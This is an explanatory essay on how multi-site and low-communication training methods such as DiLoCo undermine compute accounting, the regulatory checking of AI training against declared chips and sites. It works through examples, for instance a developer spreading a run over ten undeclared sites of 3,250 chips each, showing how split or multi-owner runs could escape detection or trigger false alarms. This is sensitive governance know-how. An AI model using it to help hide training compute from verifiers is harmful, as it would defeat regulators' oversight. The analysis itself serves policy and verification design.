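# Multi-site and low-communication AI training as a problem for compute accounting

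## Compute accounting and the single-site assumption

Compute accounting is a way of checking on AI developers through their hardware. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which require specialised chips, and those chips are physical objects with an owner and a location. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has and can estimate how much arithmetic went into its latest model can check whether those chips could have produced it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for schemes in which permitted activities have to account for all large-scale use of AI chips. The paper started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

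The usual case for governing AI through chips, rather than data or software, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which attributes four properties to computing power ("compute"). It is detectable, because training at the frontier takes thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data centre. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a handful of firms. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) gives nearly the same list as the reason compute governance is powerful, then presents its own training protocol as an attack on the bottleneck of large data centres.

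Of the four properties, detectability depends most on location. Chips are just as countable in a small building as on a large campus, but the small building is much harder to notice.

### The two sides of the comparison

A party is the company or state that declares its AI chips and answers for the declaration. It reports the chips' type, location and dates, and these chips are its declared stock. The verifier (a regulator, an inspectorate or another state) estimates how much computation was used to train a finished model. This estimate is the inferred compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

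For language models the estimate usually rests on a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 counts the operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The rule does well on cases with known answers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI training through chips, lists it at 3.14 × 10^23.

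The hardware side has a formula of its own:

capacity = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It never reaches 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on roughly 17 trillion tokens, would have an inferred compute of about 10^26 FLOP. Suppose its developer trained it in 90 days at 40% utilisation on H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips commonly used as a yardstick. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so each chip delivers 3.96 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip contributes about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 32,500 chips.

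The same result is about 70 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one H100-equivalent available for one hour. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip hardware that has the same peak speed as one H100. Chip-hours make it easier to add up stocks of different chips that were available at different times.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumptions. Shavit computes the minimum by dividing training FLOP by what one chip could do at full speed in the available days, which gives about 13,000 for this model. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% utilisation in a cost estimate, and at that rate the model needs about 43,300. The base figure, which assumes 40% utilisation, falls to about 16,250 if the run lasted 180 days instead of 90. The full-speed minimum is a better starting point for a verifier who intends to make an accusation, since no party can argue that its chips ran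 faster than their peak. For a best guess at what happened, 40% utilisation is more sensible.

European regulators already accept both ways of estimating training compute. The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm WilmerHale, in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers must keep records of how they made their estimate and notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) assess the strengths and limits of the same two approaches and count complex model architectures among the hard cases. The Commission treats the approaches as alternative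 ways to produce one estimate, whereas a verifier in compute accounting uses both and checks whether the estimate from the model agrees with the one from the chips.

A verifier learns more from a mismatch than from a match. If the declared stock is too small to have trained the model, either an assumption is wrong or the declaration omits some chips. If the stock is large enough, the party could have trained the model on it, but may instead have used those chips all quarter to answer customers' queries and trained the model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore split the search for undeclared compute into two tasks, accounting for how known data centres are used over time and making sure there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

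### The argument for looking at one site

Nothing in the arithmetic so far depends on where the chips stand. Location comes in when the verifier decides which chips to add together. The simplest choice is to take one site at a time, a site being one physical location with AI chips, such as a data-centre campus. This choice rests on an argument:

1. A large training run needs data-centre links between all its chips.
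2. So all its chips stand at one site.
3. The party has declared every site large enough for such a run.

An honestly declared model therefore fits within one declared site, and a model that fits none of them suggests undeclared chips. In the base example, the verifier looks for a declared site with at least 32,500 H100-equivalents. If the largest has only 12,000, the verifier has reason to suspect undeclared chips.

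The conclusion follows from the premises, and it described past practice fairly well. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the compute for large language models historically came from a single large data centre full of tightly connected chips. But writers on the subject commit to the three premises to very different degrees, and sometimes only imply them.

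The single-site assumption rests partly on the need for data-centre links. Shavit opens by observing that large-scale training up to 2023 had relied on hundreds or thousands of chips with high bandwidth between them, though he does not claim that training is impossible any other way. Kryś and colleagues stress in the slides for their paper that fast interconnects matter as well as computing speed. The chips in a run must keep exchanging updates, and slow links leave them idle. Sastry and colleagues rely on this most. They call frontier runs extremely communication-intensive and, on that basis, sketch a policy in which regulators would throttle the links between chips so that nobody could combine them into a large cluster. DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, weakens this premise by letting groups of chips exchange updates only rarely.

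Sastry and colleagues suggest more than assert that all the chips are at one site. Their summary places large-scale training in a cluster "hosted in a large data center". Yet a footnote defines a cluster as any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are geographically scattered, and says compute is usually concentrated because of the cost of communication. On this account, using one site is efficient but not necessary. They later write that compute governance is more effective when using a lot of compute requires a large data centre, and that better communication-efficient training could let developers split a run across several smaller ones. Multi-site training therefore doesn't refute their claim, which is weaker than saying that training must happen at one site. The US government was less careful in Executive Order 14110 of 2023 (since revoked), which defined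 a reportable cluster as one in a single data centre.

More recent work tends to state the assumption explicitly in order to question it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as the assumption that frontier training produces a concentrated, high-power signature in a single location, and argues that distributed training undermines it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the physical detectability of frontier runs the foundational premise of compute governance and says it could erode within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

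Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the 32,500 chips in the base example would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling and networking. Split evenly across ten sites, they would draw about 4 megawatts per site, which would be much harder to spot in satellite images or utility records. *Beyond Training* claims that low-communication methods can make each location's profile indistinguishable from non-AI work. That seems too strong for a site running 3,250 H100s at full load for three months, but it is more plausible for sites with a few dozen chips.

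A verification scheme has to ensure that the party declares every large site; nobody in this literature takes that as given. Shavit says the verifier must know which chips a party owns and that there are no secret stockpiles. He proposes a directory that follows each chip from the factory to its final owner, but concedes that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023 and that governments may be unable even to locate many of them. Sastry and colleagues expect most data centres to be easy to identify from above. They allow that some could be underground or inside other industrial facilities, though they note that no one had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. Shavit's directory lists chips by owner, and his minimum-chip calculation uses all the chips a party owns, wherever they are, so it doesn't need the single-site assumption.

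### False alarms and missed violations

If a premise is false, the verifier can suspect a party that declared everything (a false alarm) or fail to notice a party that broke the rules (a missed violation).

Suppose a company declares three sites with 12,000 H100s each and trains the 10^26 FLOP model across all three. Its 36,000 chips provide about 78 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the model needs 70 million, so the declared chips account for the training run. But a verifier who checks site by site finds no location with more than 12,000 chips and concludes that the company is hiding something.

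A verifier could miss a violation if the rules require parties to declare only sites with 10,000 chips or more. Suppose a company places 3,250 chips at each of ten sites, declares none of them, trains the same model and keeps it to itself. The verifier searches for a location that could host 32,500 chips, finds none, and reports that no run of this size took place. Splitting a run can also get around limits on single computing jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model from the research institute RAND in which a developer could in theory disguise the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

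A more lenient test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more hidden chips. To clear the honest company with three sites, the verifier would have to accept a 12,000-chip site as a sufficient explanation for a 32,500-chip model. The same test would then clear a company that declares one 12,000-chip site and hides another 20,500 chips. Adding up the three sites removes this false alarm without making hidden chips harder to detect. Baker and colleagues rate every verification mechanism by its false alarms as well as its effectiveness.

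### Spread over sites, spread over owners

Adding up a company's sites only helps if the company owns all the chips used in a run. A run can also use chips from several owners, which is a separate issue from the distance between sites, although writers often use the same words for both.

Kryś and colleagues propose distinguishing distributed from decentralised training. They define distributed training as training across several physically distant pools of compute, with a central entity coordinating the process, and decentralised training as training on pools that a community provides, with no central coordinator. They also classify runs by whether they involve one or many contributing parties and one or many locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is their example of one party at one location, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is their example of one party at many. Their example of many parties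 at many locations is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors. They give only a question mark for many parties at one location, although several firms that rent halls on the same campus and pool their chips would fit that category.

The definitions distinguish runs by who coordinates them, which is not quite the distinction compute accounting needs. If two companies lend chips to a joint run under a common project office, the run counts as distributed because the office coordinates it, but its chips still appear in two different declarations. Kryś and colleagues also acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by mid-2025, so INTELLECT-1 does not quite meet the definition it illustrates. For adding up chips, it is clearer to use two terms that can both apply to the same run: a multi-site run has chips at several distant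 sites, and a multi-owner run has chips that belong to several owners.

Renting complicates this further because the developer and the owner of the chips may be different companies, even when the whole run happens in one building. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI development uses chips accessed through a cloud provider.

When one owner spreads a training run across several sites, the site-by-site comparison fails, but the owner's total compute still accounts for the run because the same work has to be done. Kryś and colleagues state that low-communication training does not mean developers need less compute. When several owners share a run, no single owner's total accounts for it. For example, if two companies each contribute 16,250 chips to the base example, a verifier who looks at only one of them will find too few chips to have trained the model.

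Shavit noticed this problem with inspections. In his scheme, the verifier inspects a random sample of a party's chips, hoping to catch at least one that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 32,500 of them for the run. Assuming that inspecting a chip always shows whether it took part, six random inspections are enough for a 90% chance of catching one that did. If ten companies of that size contribute 3,250 chips each, a verifier inspecting only one company needs about 70 inspections for the same chance, and with six would miss the run about four times in five. Shavit proposes that an international verifier treat all parties as one large party that owns the world's chips. He expects this to take many more inspections and to be feasible only for the largest runs.

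## How one training run is spread over distant sites

Sites that share a training run can each do their part of the arithmetic at full speed, but they are all adjusting the same model, so they have to exchange results. The training method determines how much data they exchange and how often. One reason to spread out a run is to draw electricity from several places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates this with a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

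### Ordinary data-parallel training

In one training step, the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which has one number per parameter and shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times.

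The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, which *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) describes as giving every node a complete copy of the model and its own batches of data. A learner is a group of chips that holds its own copy. All learners start a step with identical parameters, and each computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. They average these gradients and all apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. Averaging over eight equal parts gives the same gradient as processing the whole batch in one place, so eight learners produce the same model as one large machine, but they have to exchange gradients at every step.

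For a model with 100 billion parameters, 2 bytes per gradient value and 10-second steps, the traffic is:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB per step

200 GB ÷ 10 seconds = 20 GB per second = 160 Gbit/s

Each site has to send and receive at that rate. The chips within a site can average their gradients locally first, so the long-distance link carries one gradient per site, however many chips the site has. Traffic does grow with the number of sites. If n sites pass the data around a ring, each site's traffic is multiplied by 2(n − 1)/n, a formula used in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026). The factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, so each of eight sites would need 280 Gbit/s.

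*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work, describes 2 to 5 Gbit/s as relatively achievable over existing connections between data centres. Data-parallel training of this model would need at least 32 times that bandwidth.

If the learners exchange once every 500 steps, the average falls to 160 ÷ 500 = 0.32 Gbit/s. But each exchange sends 200 GB at once, after 83 minutes of training. A 2 Gbit/s link takes about 13 minutes to carry that much data, and chips that wait for the transfer are idle 14% of the time.

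The trillion-parameter model in the base example needs ten times the traffic, or an average of 3.2 Gbit/s with an exchange every 500 steps. Over 90 days of 10-second steps, each of two sites would send about 3,100 terabytes, compared with about 1.6 million terabytes if they exchanged data at every step.

### DiLoCo

Learners that simply skip exchanges drift apart, because each one trains on different data. DiLoCo lets them drift for a while and then combines what they did. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated averaging, an earlier method for training on mobile phones that keep their data private. One round goes as follows:

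1. Every learner starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each learner trains alone for H steps on its own part of the data, using an ordinary optimiser (the inner optimiser). DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adapts the size of the change for each parameter. The default for H is 500.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the old shared ones. The average of these differences over all learners is the outer gradient.
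4. A second optimiser (the outer optimiser) uses the outer gradient to update the shared parameters, and every learner receives the result.

In symbols:

Δ(t) = (1/M) × Σₘ [θ(t−1) − θₘ(t)]

v(t) = μ × v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × [Δ(t) + μ × v(t)]

Here t is the round number, M is the number of learners and Σₘ sums over them. θ(t−1) is the shared parameters at the start of the round, θₘ(t) is the parameters of learner m after its H local steps, and Δ(t) is the outer gradient. The last two lines are a common way of writing Nesterov momentum, the outer optimiser in DiLoCo. The quantity v is a running total of past outer gradients in which older ones gradually fade. The momentum μ sets how slowly they fade, and the outer learning rate η sets the size of the update. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

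Suppose two learners start a round with a parameter at a shared value of 1.00 and end it at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so the outer gradient is their average, 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. With the momentum term v starting at zero, the Nesterov step is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.106, and the new shared value is 0.894. If the next round produces the same outer gradient, the step grows to 0.152. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that continue in the same direction from round to round. If one learner had raised the parameter by 0.10 and the other had lowered it by 0.10, the outer gradient would have been zero.

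The new weights are subtracted from the old ones because a gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises, and optimisers move against it. DiLoCo can therefore treat 500 steps of training as if they were one gradient. The choice of outer optimiser also matters, because plain averaging and Adam both performed poorly in this role.

With H = 1 and plain gradient descent as the inner optimiser, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data-parallel training with a large batch. At the other extreme, the learners average their parameters only once, at the end. In between, a larger H reduces traffic but gives the learners more time to diverge. On a model with 150 million parameters, raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 20 and worsened perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%.

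The models in the 2023 experiments had between 60 million and 400 million parameters, and Douillard and colleagues noted that the leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger. The researchers also assumed that all learners ran at the same speed. Otherwise, faster learners would have to wait for slower ones at the end of every round.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo lowers average traffic by a factor of H but does not lower peak traffic, because every learner sends its whole model at once and then waits for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed the timing of the exchange.

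They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, one is exchanged at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 steps of local training between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same. The 100-billion-parameter model in their simulations has 108 layers, which makes 36 fragments of three layers each. In the earlier example with H = 500, this would replace the 200 GB burst with bursts of about 5.6 GB, roughly every 14 steps.

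The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The shared version arrives τ steps late, by which time each learner has changed its own version further, so the software mixes the two:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × shared version

The learner discards its own changes to the fragment if α = 0 and the other learners' changes if α = 1. Delays of up to ten steps barely affected quality, but Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five because longer delays hardly reduce waiting further. If each step takes 10 seconds, a five-step delay gives the 5.6 GB fragment 50 seconds to cross the link, which requires about 0.9 Gbit/s.

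The paper also simulates how fast the link between sites would have to be for chips to spend 95% of their time computing instead of communicating. This share is not what compute accounting means by utilisation. The results below are for a model with 100 billion parameters, 4.9-second steps and H = 100 in every version of DiLoCo.

| Method | Link speed needed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 390.7 |
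| DiLoCo | 49.4 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, fragments only | 11.0 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, with overlap | 5.2 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, with overlap and 4-bit values | 1.1 |

The simulation leaves out the links inside each data centre, so these estimates cover only one bottleneck in the system. The gap between the first and last rows is still far too large for that omission to explain.

A larger model does not necessarily need a faster link. The last method in the table needs 2.0 Gbit/s for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.1 Gbit/s for one with 100 billion. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls the reason for this the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, but each matrix contains only n² numbers to send. As models grow, computing therefore takes longer relative to sending, which leaves more time to send data while the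 chips compute. This holds only if the training steps get longer. A developer who adds chips to every site to shorten the steps needs a faster link again.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token are less suited to multi-site training, because the learners have to exchange all the parameters while only the active ones count towards training compute. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which Douillard and colleagues count about 35 billion as active for any one token. In the simulation, 4 Gbit/s was still enough to keep the chips computing almost all the time, compared with about 1,000 Gbit/s for data-parallel training.

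Overlapping seems to depend on exchanging the model in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which presents another variant, reports testing the overlap while exchanging the whole model at once. With a five-step delay and H = 100, the loss spiked and training broke down after about 900 steps, and with H = 30 it broke down after about 500. The researchers had to reimplement the overlap method because no code was public, but they checked the details with its inventors.

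### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo the learners still move in lockstep, so one failed or slow site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, released in April 2026, removes the lockstep by adding a central synchroniser, a program that keeps the shared parameters and runs the outer optimiser. The synchroniser needs only ordinary processors, not AI chips. The learners train continuously without waiting for the synchroniser or for one another.

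After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due for an exchange, the synchroniser waits until at least K of the M learners have reported. K is the minimum quorum, and Decoupled DiLoCo normally sets it to 1. The synchroniser collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their changes and performs the outer step. It then sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions and continue training.

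With a quorum of 1, the synchroniser would often combine the work of a single learner, and in one test this clearly lowered the model's scores. It therefore waits a little longer after reaching the quorum. This grace window has to fit into the available slack:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

Suppose τ is 2 and a step takes 10 seconds. If the quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronising takes 9, the synchroniser has 8 seconds to spare and can use most of them to wait for slower learners.

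Learners of different speeds have done different amounts of work by the time they report, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

If learner A takes 24 steps of 1 million tokens and learner B takes 12 steps of the same size, A gets twice B's weight, in proportion to the tokens each processed. But if B instead takes 24 steps of half a million tokens, A gets four times B's weight, though it still processes only twice as many tokens. The formula favours learners that process more text per step, whose changes the team considers higher quality.

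Simply averaging the changes that learners propose would also alter the size of the outer step whenever a learner joined or dropped out. The changes are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of M changes is shorter than each of them by a factor of about √M. The average has about 35% of the original length with eight learners and 50% with four. For most of the model, the team averages the lengths and directions separately and then recombines them, which keeps the step about the same size.

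A learner that stops briefly can resume with slightly outdated parameters and catch up as new fragments arrive. One that is new to the run or has been down for a long time first copies the parameters and the inner optimiser's state from a working learner, while storing incoming updates. The copy is three times the size of the model and has to arrive within H steps. For 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes per value, that is 600 GB. With H = 24, the team's setting, and 10-second steps, the transfer needs 20 Gbit/s on top of the normal traffic. Joining a run can therefore require a much faster connection than taking part in it, although a larger H relaxes the deadline.

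Decoupled DiLoCo keeps the low traffic of its predecessor. In Google's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with 1-second steps, traffic was 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit values, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data-parallel training. Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

### Compressing the updates

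The averages above assume 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Quantisation reduces this by rounding each value to one of a few levels. Streaming DiLoCo uses 4 bits, one for the sign and three for an exponent, so every change becomes plus or minus a power of two. The learners add the changes together at full precision. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality. Using 4 bits lowers the average in the 100-billion-parameter example from 0.32 to 0.08 Gbit/s. In their largest comparison of total traffic, 4-bit values and an exchange every 100 steps together cut the data exchanged by a factor of 400.

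Another approach is to send only the largest changes. This is called Top-k selection, and *Covenant-72B* (2026), which describes a run over the internet with a 72-billion-parameter model, combines it with quantisation in a method named SparseLoCo. For each learner:

sent = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

new e = β × e + Δ − sent

Δ is the learner's change over the round, Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and Q rounds what remains. The error buffer e stores whatever the learner has not yet sent, and β makes old entries fade slowly. Suppose β is 0.95 and one parameter changes by 0.01 in every round, too little to be among the k largest values. Its total with the buffer is 0.010 after one round, 0.0195 after two and 0.0285 after three, and eventually it is large enough to be sent, so small but persistent changes are delayed rather than lost.

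SparseLoCo selects the values to send separately within each block of 4,096 parameters. A position in a block takes at most 12 bits to record, so a 2-bit value and its position take at most 14 bits together. If a learner sent 64 values from each block, it would transmit 896 bits per block instead of 65,536, a reduction by a factor of 73.

Results differ on how far updates can be compressed. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found 4 bits harmless, but 2 bits raised the loss by 32%. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) uses 2 bits in its main experiments with SparseLoCo. SparseLoCo's error buffer probably accounts for much of the difference, since it carries the rounding error into the next round. The SparseLoCo experiments also had eight learners exchanging every 15 steps, so each update had less information to convey. A verifier estimating the least traffic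 a run could produce therefore can't just multiply the best figure for H by the best figure for compression.

### When one learner cannot hold the model

Every version of DiLoCo needs learners that can hold the whole model. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter, made up of one 4-byte number for the parameter itself and two for the inner optimiser. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds two more numbers per parameter, although Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of these in ordinary memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1.2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a learner needs at least 15 of them, plus room for intermediate results. The trillion-parameter model of the base example needs at least 150.

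A site with 3,250 H100s easily meets this requirement. It divides the model among its own chips, using the fast links inside the building, and still works with the other sites as one learner. But an owner with eight H100s can't fit either model on them and has to split it with others over slow links.

The usual way to split a model across sites is pipeline parallelism. *ResBM* (2026) describes how each device holds some of the layers, passes its intermediate results (activations) forward to the next device and receives gradients back. This traffic crosses the link at every step. Suppose a learner processes 1 million tokens in a 10-second step, and each token has 12,288 activations (the width of GPT-3) of 2 bytes each. A single cut through the model then carries about 25 GB in each direction per step, or 20 Gbit/s, which is over 60 times the average for DiLoCo with H = 500. Faster chips need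 even more bandwidth because they process more tokens per second. Fully sharded training, which spreads each layer over many devices, needs still more communication than pipeline parallelism. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* names fully sharded training as the central reason why large-model training uses links approaching 1 terabyte per second.

Activations are also harder to compress than the changes DiLoCo sends, since an error introduced at one cut passes through all the later layers. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the model so that its activations stay within a small, predefined set of directions, from which the next layers can reconstruct them fully. The paper claims that, for models on the scale of a billion parameters, this cuts traffic by a factor of up to 100 and allows training over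 connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s. Ryabinin and colleagues dealt with unreliable devices by forming temporary pipelines and rebalancing them after a failure, which they demonstrated on a model with 1 billion shared parameters.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls pipeline-parallel training over slow networks "now well established". That may be true for models with a few billion parameters, but none of these demonstrations comes near the scale of the base example. For now, the memory a learner needs sets a practical lower limit on the size of a site in a very large run, unless its owner accepts far more traffic.

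### Unequal shares, mixed chips and changing sites

Sites may contribute unequal shares of the compute. Since all the sites train the same model, each site's share of the compute equals its share of the tokens. Counting sites or learners is a poor way to estimate these shares. Google's 12-billion-parameter run had eight learners in four regions, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. If each learner processed the same number of tokens, the regions' shares ranged from 12.5% to 37.5%. The weights that the synchroniser gives to learners are also a poor measure of compute, since a learner with two thirds of the tokens can have 80% of the weight. The site that runs the synchroniser may have no AI chips to declare, even though it holds the shared model.

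A single run may also use different types of chips. The 2023 version of DiLoCo already allowed this, provided that the chips within each learner were alike, but faster learners had to wait for slower ones. If two learners have to take the same number of equal steps and one is twice as fast, the faster one is idle half the time, and its chip-hours overstate its contribution. With Decoupled DiLoCo, both can work continuously, and the faster one does two thirds of the work. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested a mix of two generations of TPUs, Google's own chips, and matched the quality of a run in which all learners waited for each other.

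To convert such a mix into H100-equivalents, a verifier must know exactly which chips were used, and this is easy to get wrong. The team lists the two types as v5e and v5p in its text but as v6e and v5p in its results table, and Douillard also lists v6e and v5p. A v6e has more than four times the peak speed of a v5e, according to Google's published specifications.

The set of sites may change during a run. Douillard and colleagues tested this in 2023 by raising the number of learners from one to eight in one run and lowering it from eight to one in another. The two models were about equally good, because quality depended on the total compute and hardly on when it was available.

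The Decoupled DiLoCo Team started with four permanent learners and added up to twelve temporary ones to imitate chips that are idle at night. With all twelve added, the run used the same total compute but took only 62% as long as with the four alone. The permanent learners could have supplied only about 62% of the compute in that time. If the base example had used the same pattern, a verifier who counted only the permanent chips could not have accounted for about 26 million of the 70 million chip-hours.

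To count the temporary chips, the verifier needs to know the dates when each site joined and left. Decoupled DiLoCo can already supply these from its synchroniser's log, which records token counts, failures and recoveries so that engineers can replay a run exactly. The log would also show each learner's share of the work. However, the developer keeps the log, and would have a reason to edit it if it were hiding chips.

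## Training runs carried out across sites and owners so far

The single-site assumption is based on the premise that a large training run needs data-centre links between all its chips. Google trained its first Gemini models, released in December 2023, without such links between all the chips and without DiLoCo. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that the training ran across several sites and several clusters within those sites. Google grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096 and used ordinary data-parallel training over its network, with each superpod as one learner.

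The premise therefore held within each superpod but not between them. A company that owns both the data centres and the fibre can pay for links fast enough to exchange gradients at every step.

### One owner, several sites

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on several clusters at once. Like Google, it published neither the model's size nor its training compute. OpenAI has described training jobs whose machines fill most of a data centre, or several data centres on the same electricity grid, so the clusters may have been fairly close together.

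"Several data centres" can also mean several buildings on one campus, which count as one site. Epoch AI writes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Based on its estimate of the chip count, it suspects there were two to four, possibly all on Google's New Albany campus. It is less clear whether Google's data centres in Iowa and Nebraska count as one site. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data-centre construction, counted three about 15 miles from each other and a fourth about 50 miles away, and forecast that together they would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

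The clearest measurement of how much distance slows training comes from NVIDIA, which ran the same training job at one site and then across two. The model was Nemotron-4 340B, with 340 billion parameters. In the first test, all 3,072 chips were in an Oracle data centre in Chicago. In the second, half were in Chicago and half were about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia, and a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site throughput, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

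The two data centres still exchanged gradients at every step, so the training should produce the same model as a single site would. The software cut each exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing, which hid most of the delay. The same work then takes about 4% more chip-hours.

This was a test of speed, and NVIDIA published no token count or link speed. The link must have been fast, though, because a gradient for 340 billion parameters takes up 680 GB at 2 bytes per value. With 10-second steps, each site would have to send 544 Gbit/s, over a hundred times what Google's Decoupled DiLoCo run used.

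If the chips were H100s, which NVIDIA doesn't specify, all 3,072 could have delivered about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 49% utilisation. The half in each data centre could have delivered only about 5.8 × 10^24. A verifier checking each data centre separately for runs above the European notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have cleared both, even though together they could exceed it.

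Google's run with a 12-billion-parameter model, which Douillard announced in April 2026, is the main demonstration of low-communication training by a single owner. It joined four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s and finished more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have over those links. That factor is plausible because ordinary data-parallel training would have to send the model's gradient at every step. At 2 bytes per value, the gradient is 24 GB, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at these speeds.

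Douillard also reports that models from Google's Gemma 4 family scored 64.1% on average with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with conventional training. These scores come from real training runs, whereas Google's results on the method's performance under frequent hardware failures come from simulations.

Google gives no token count for the 12-billion-parameter model, but the model's size limits how much compute the run can plausibly have used. If it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V3 did, the run would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the base example. The run shows that the method works between real data centres, but it was far too small to show that the method works for a frontier model.

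For a much larger run, Epoch AI's evidence is a design on paper. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI placed data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and joined them with 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. The design again uses ordinary data-parallel training, and its numbers fit together as follows:

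- The model has 72 trillion parameters, so one gradient at 16 bits per value is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits).
- The run consists of 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. To lengthen it by no more than 5%, each exchange has to finish within about a quarter of a second.
- Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. A link of 6 petabits per second sends the gradient in another 190 milliseconds, which meets the target.

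Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would still cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres, excluding chips. The exchanges would add at most five days to the run.

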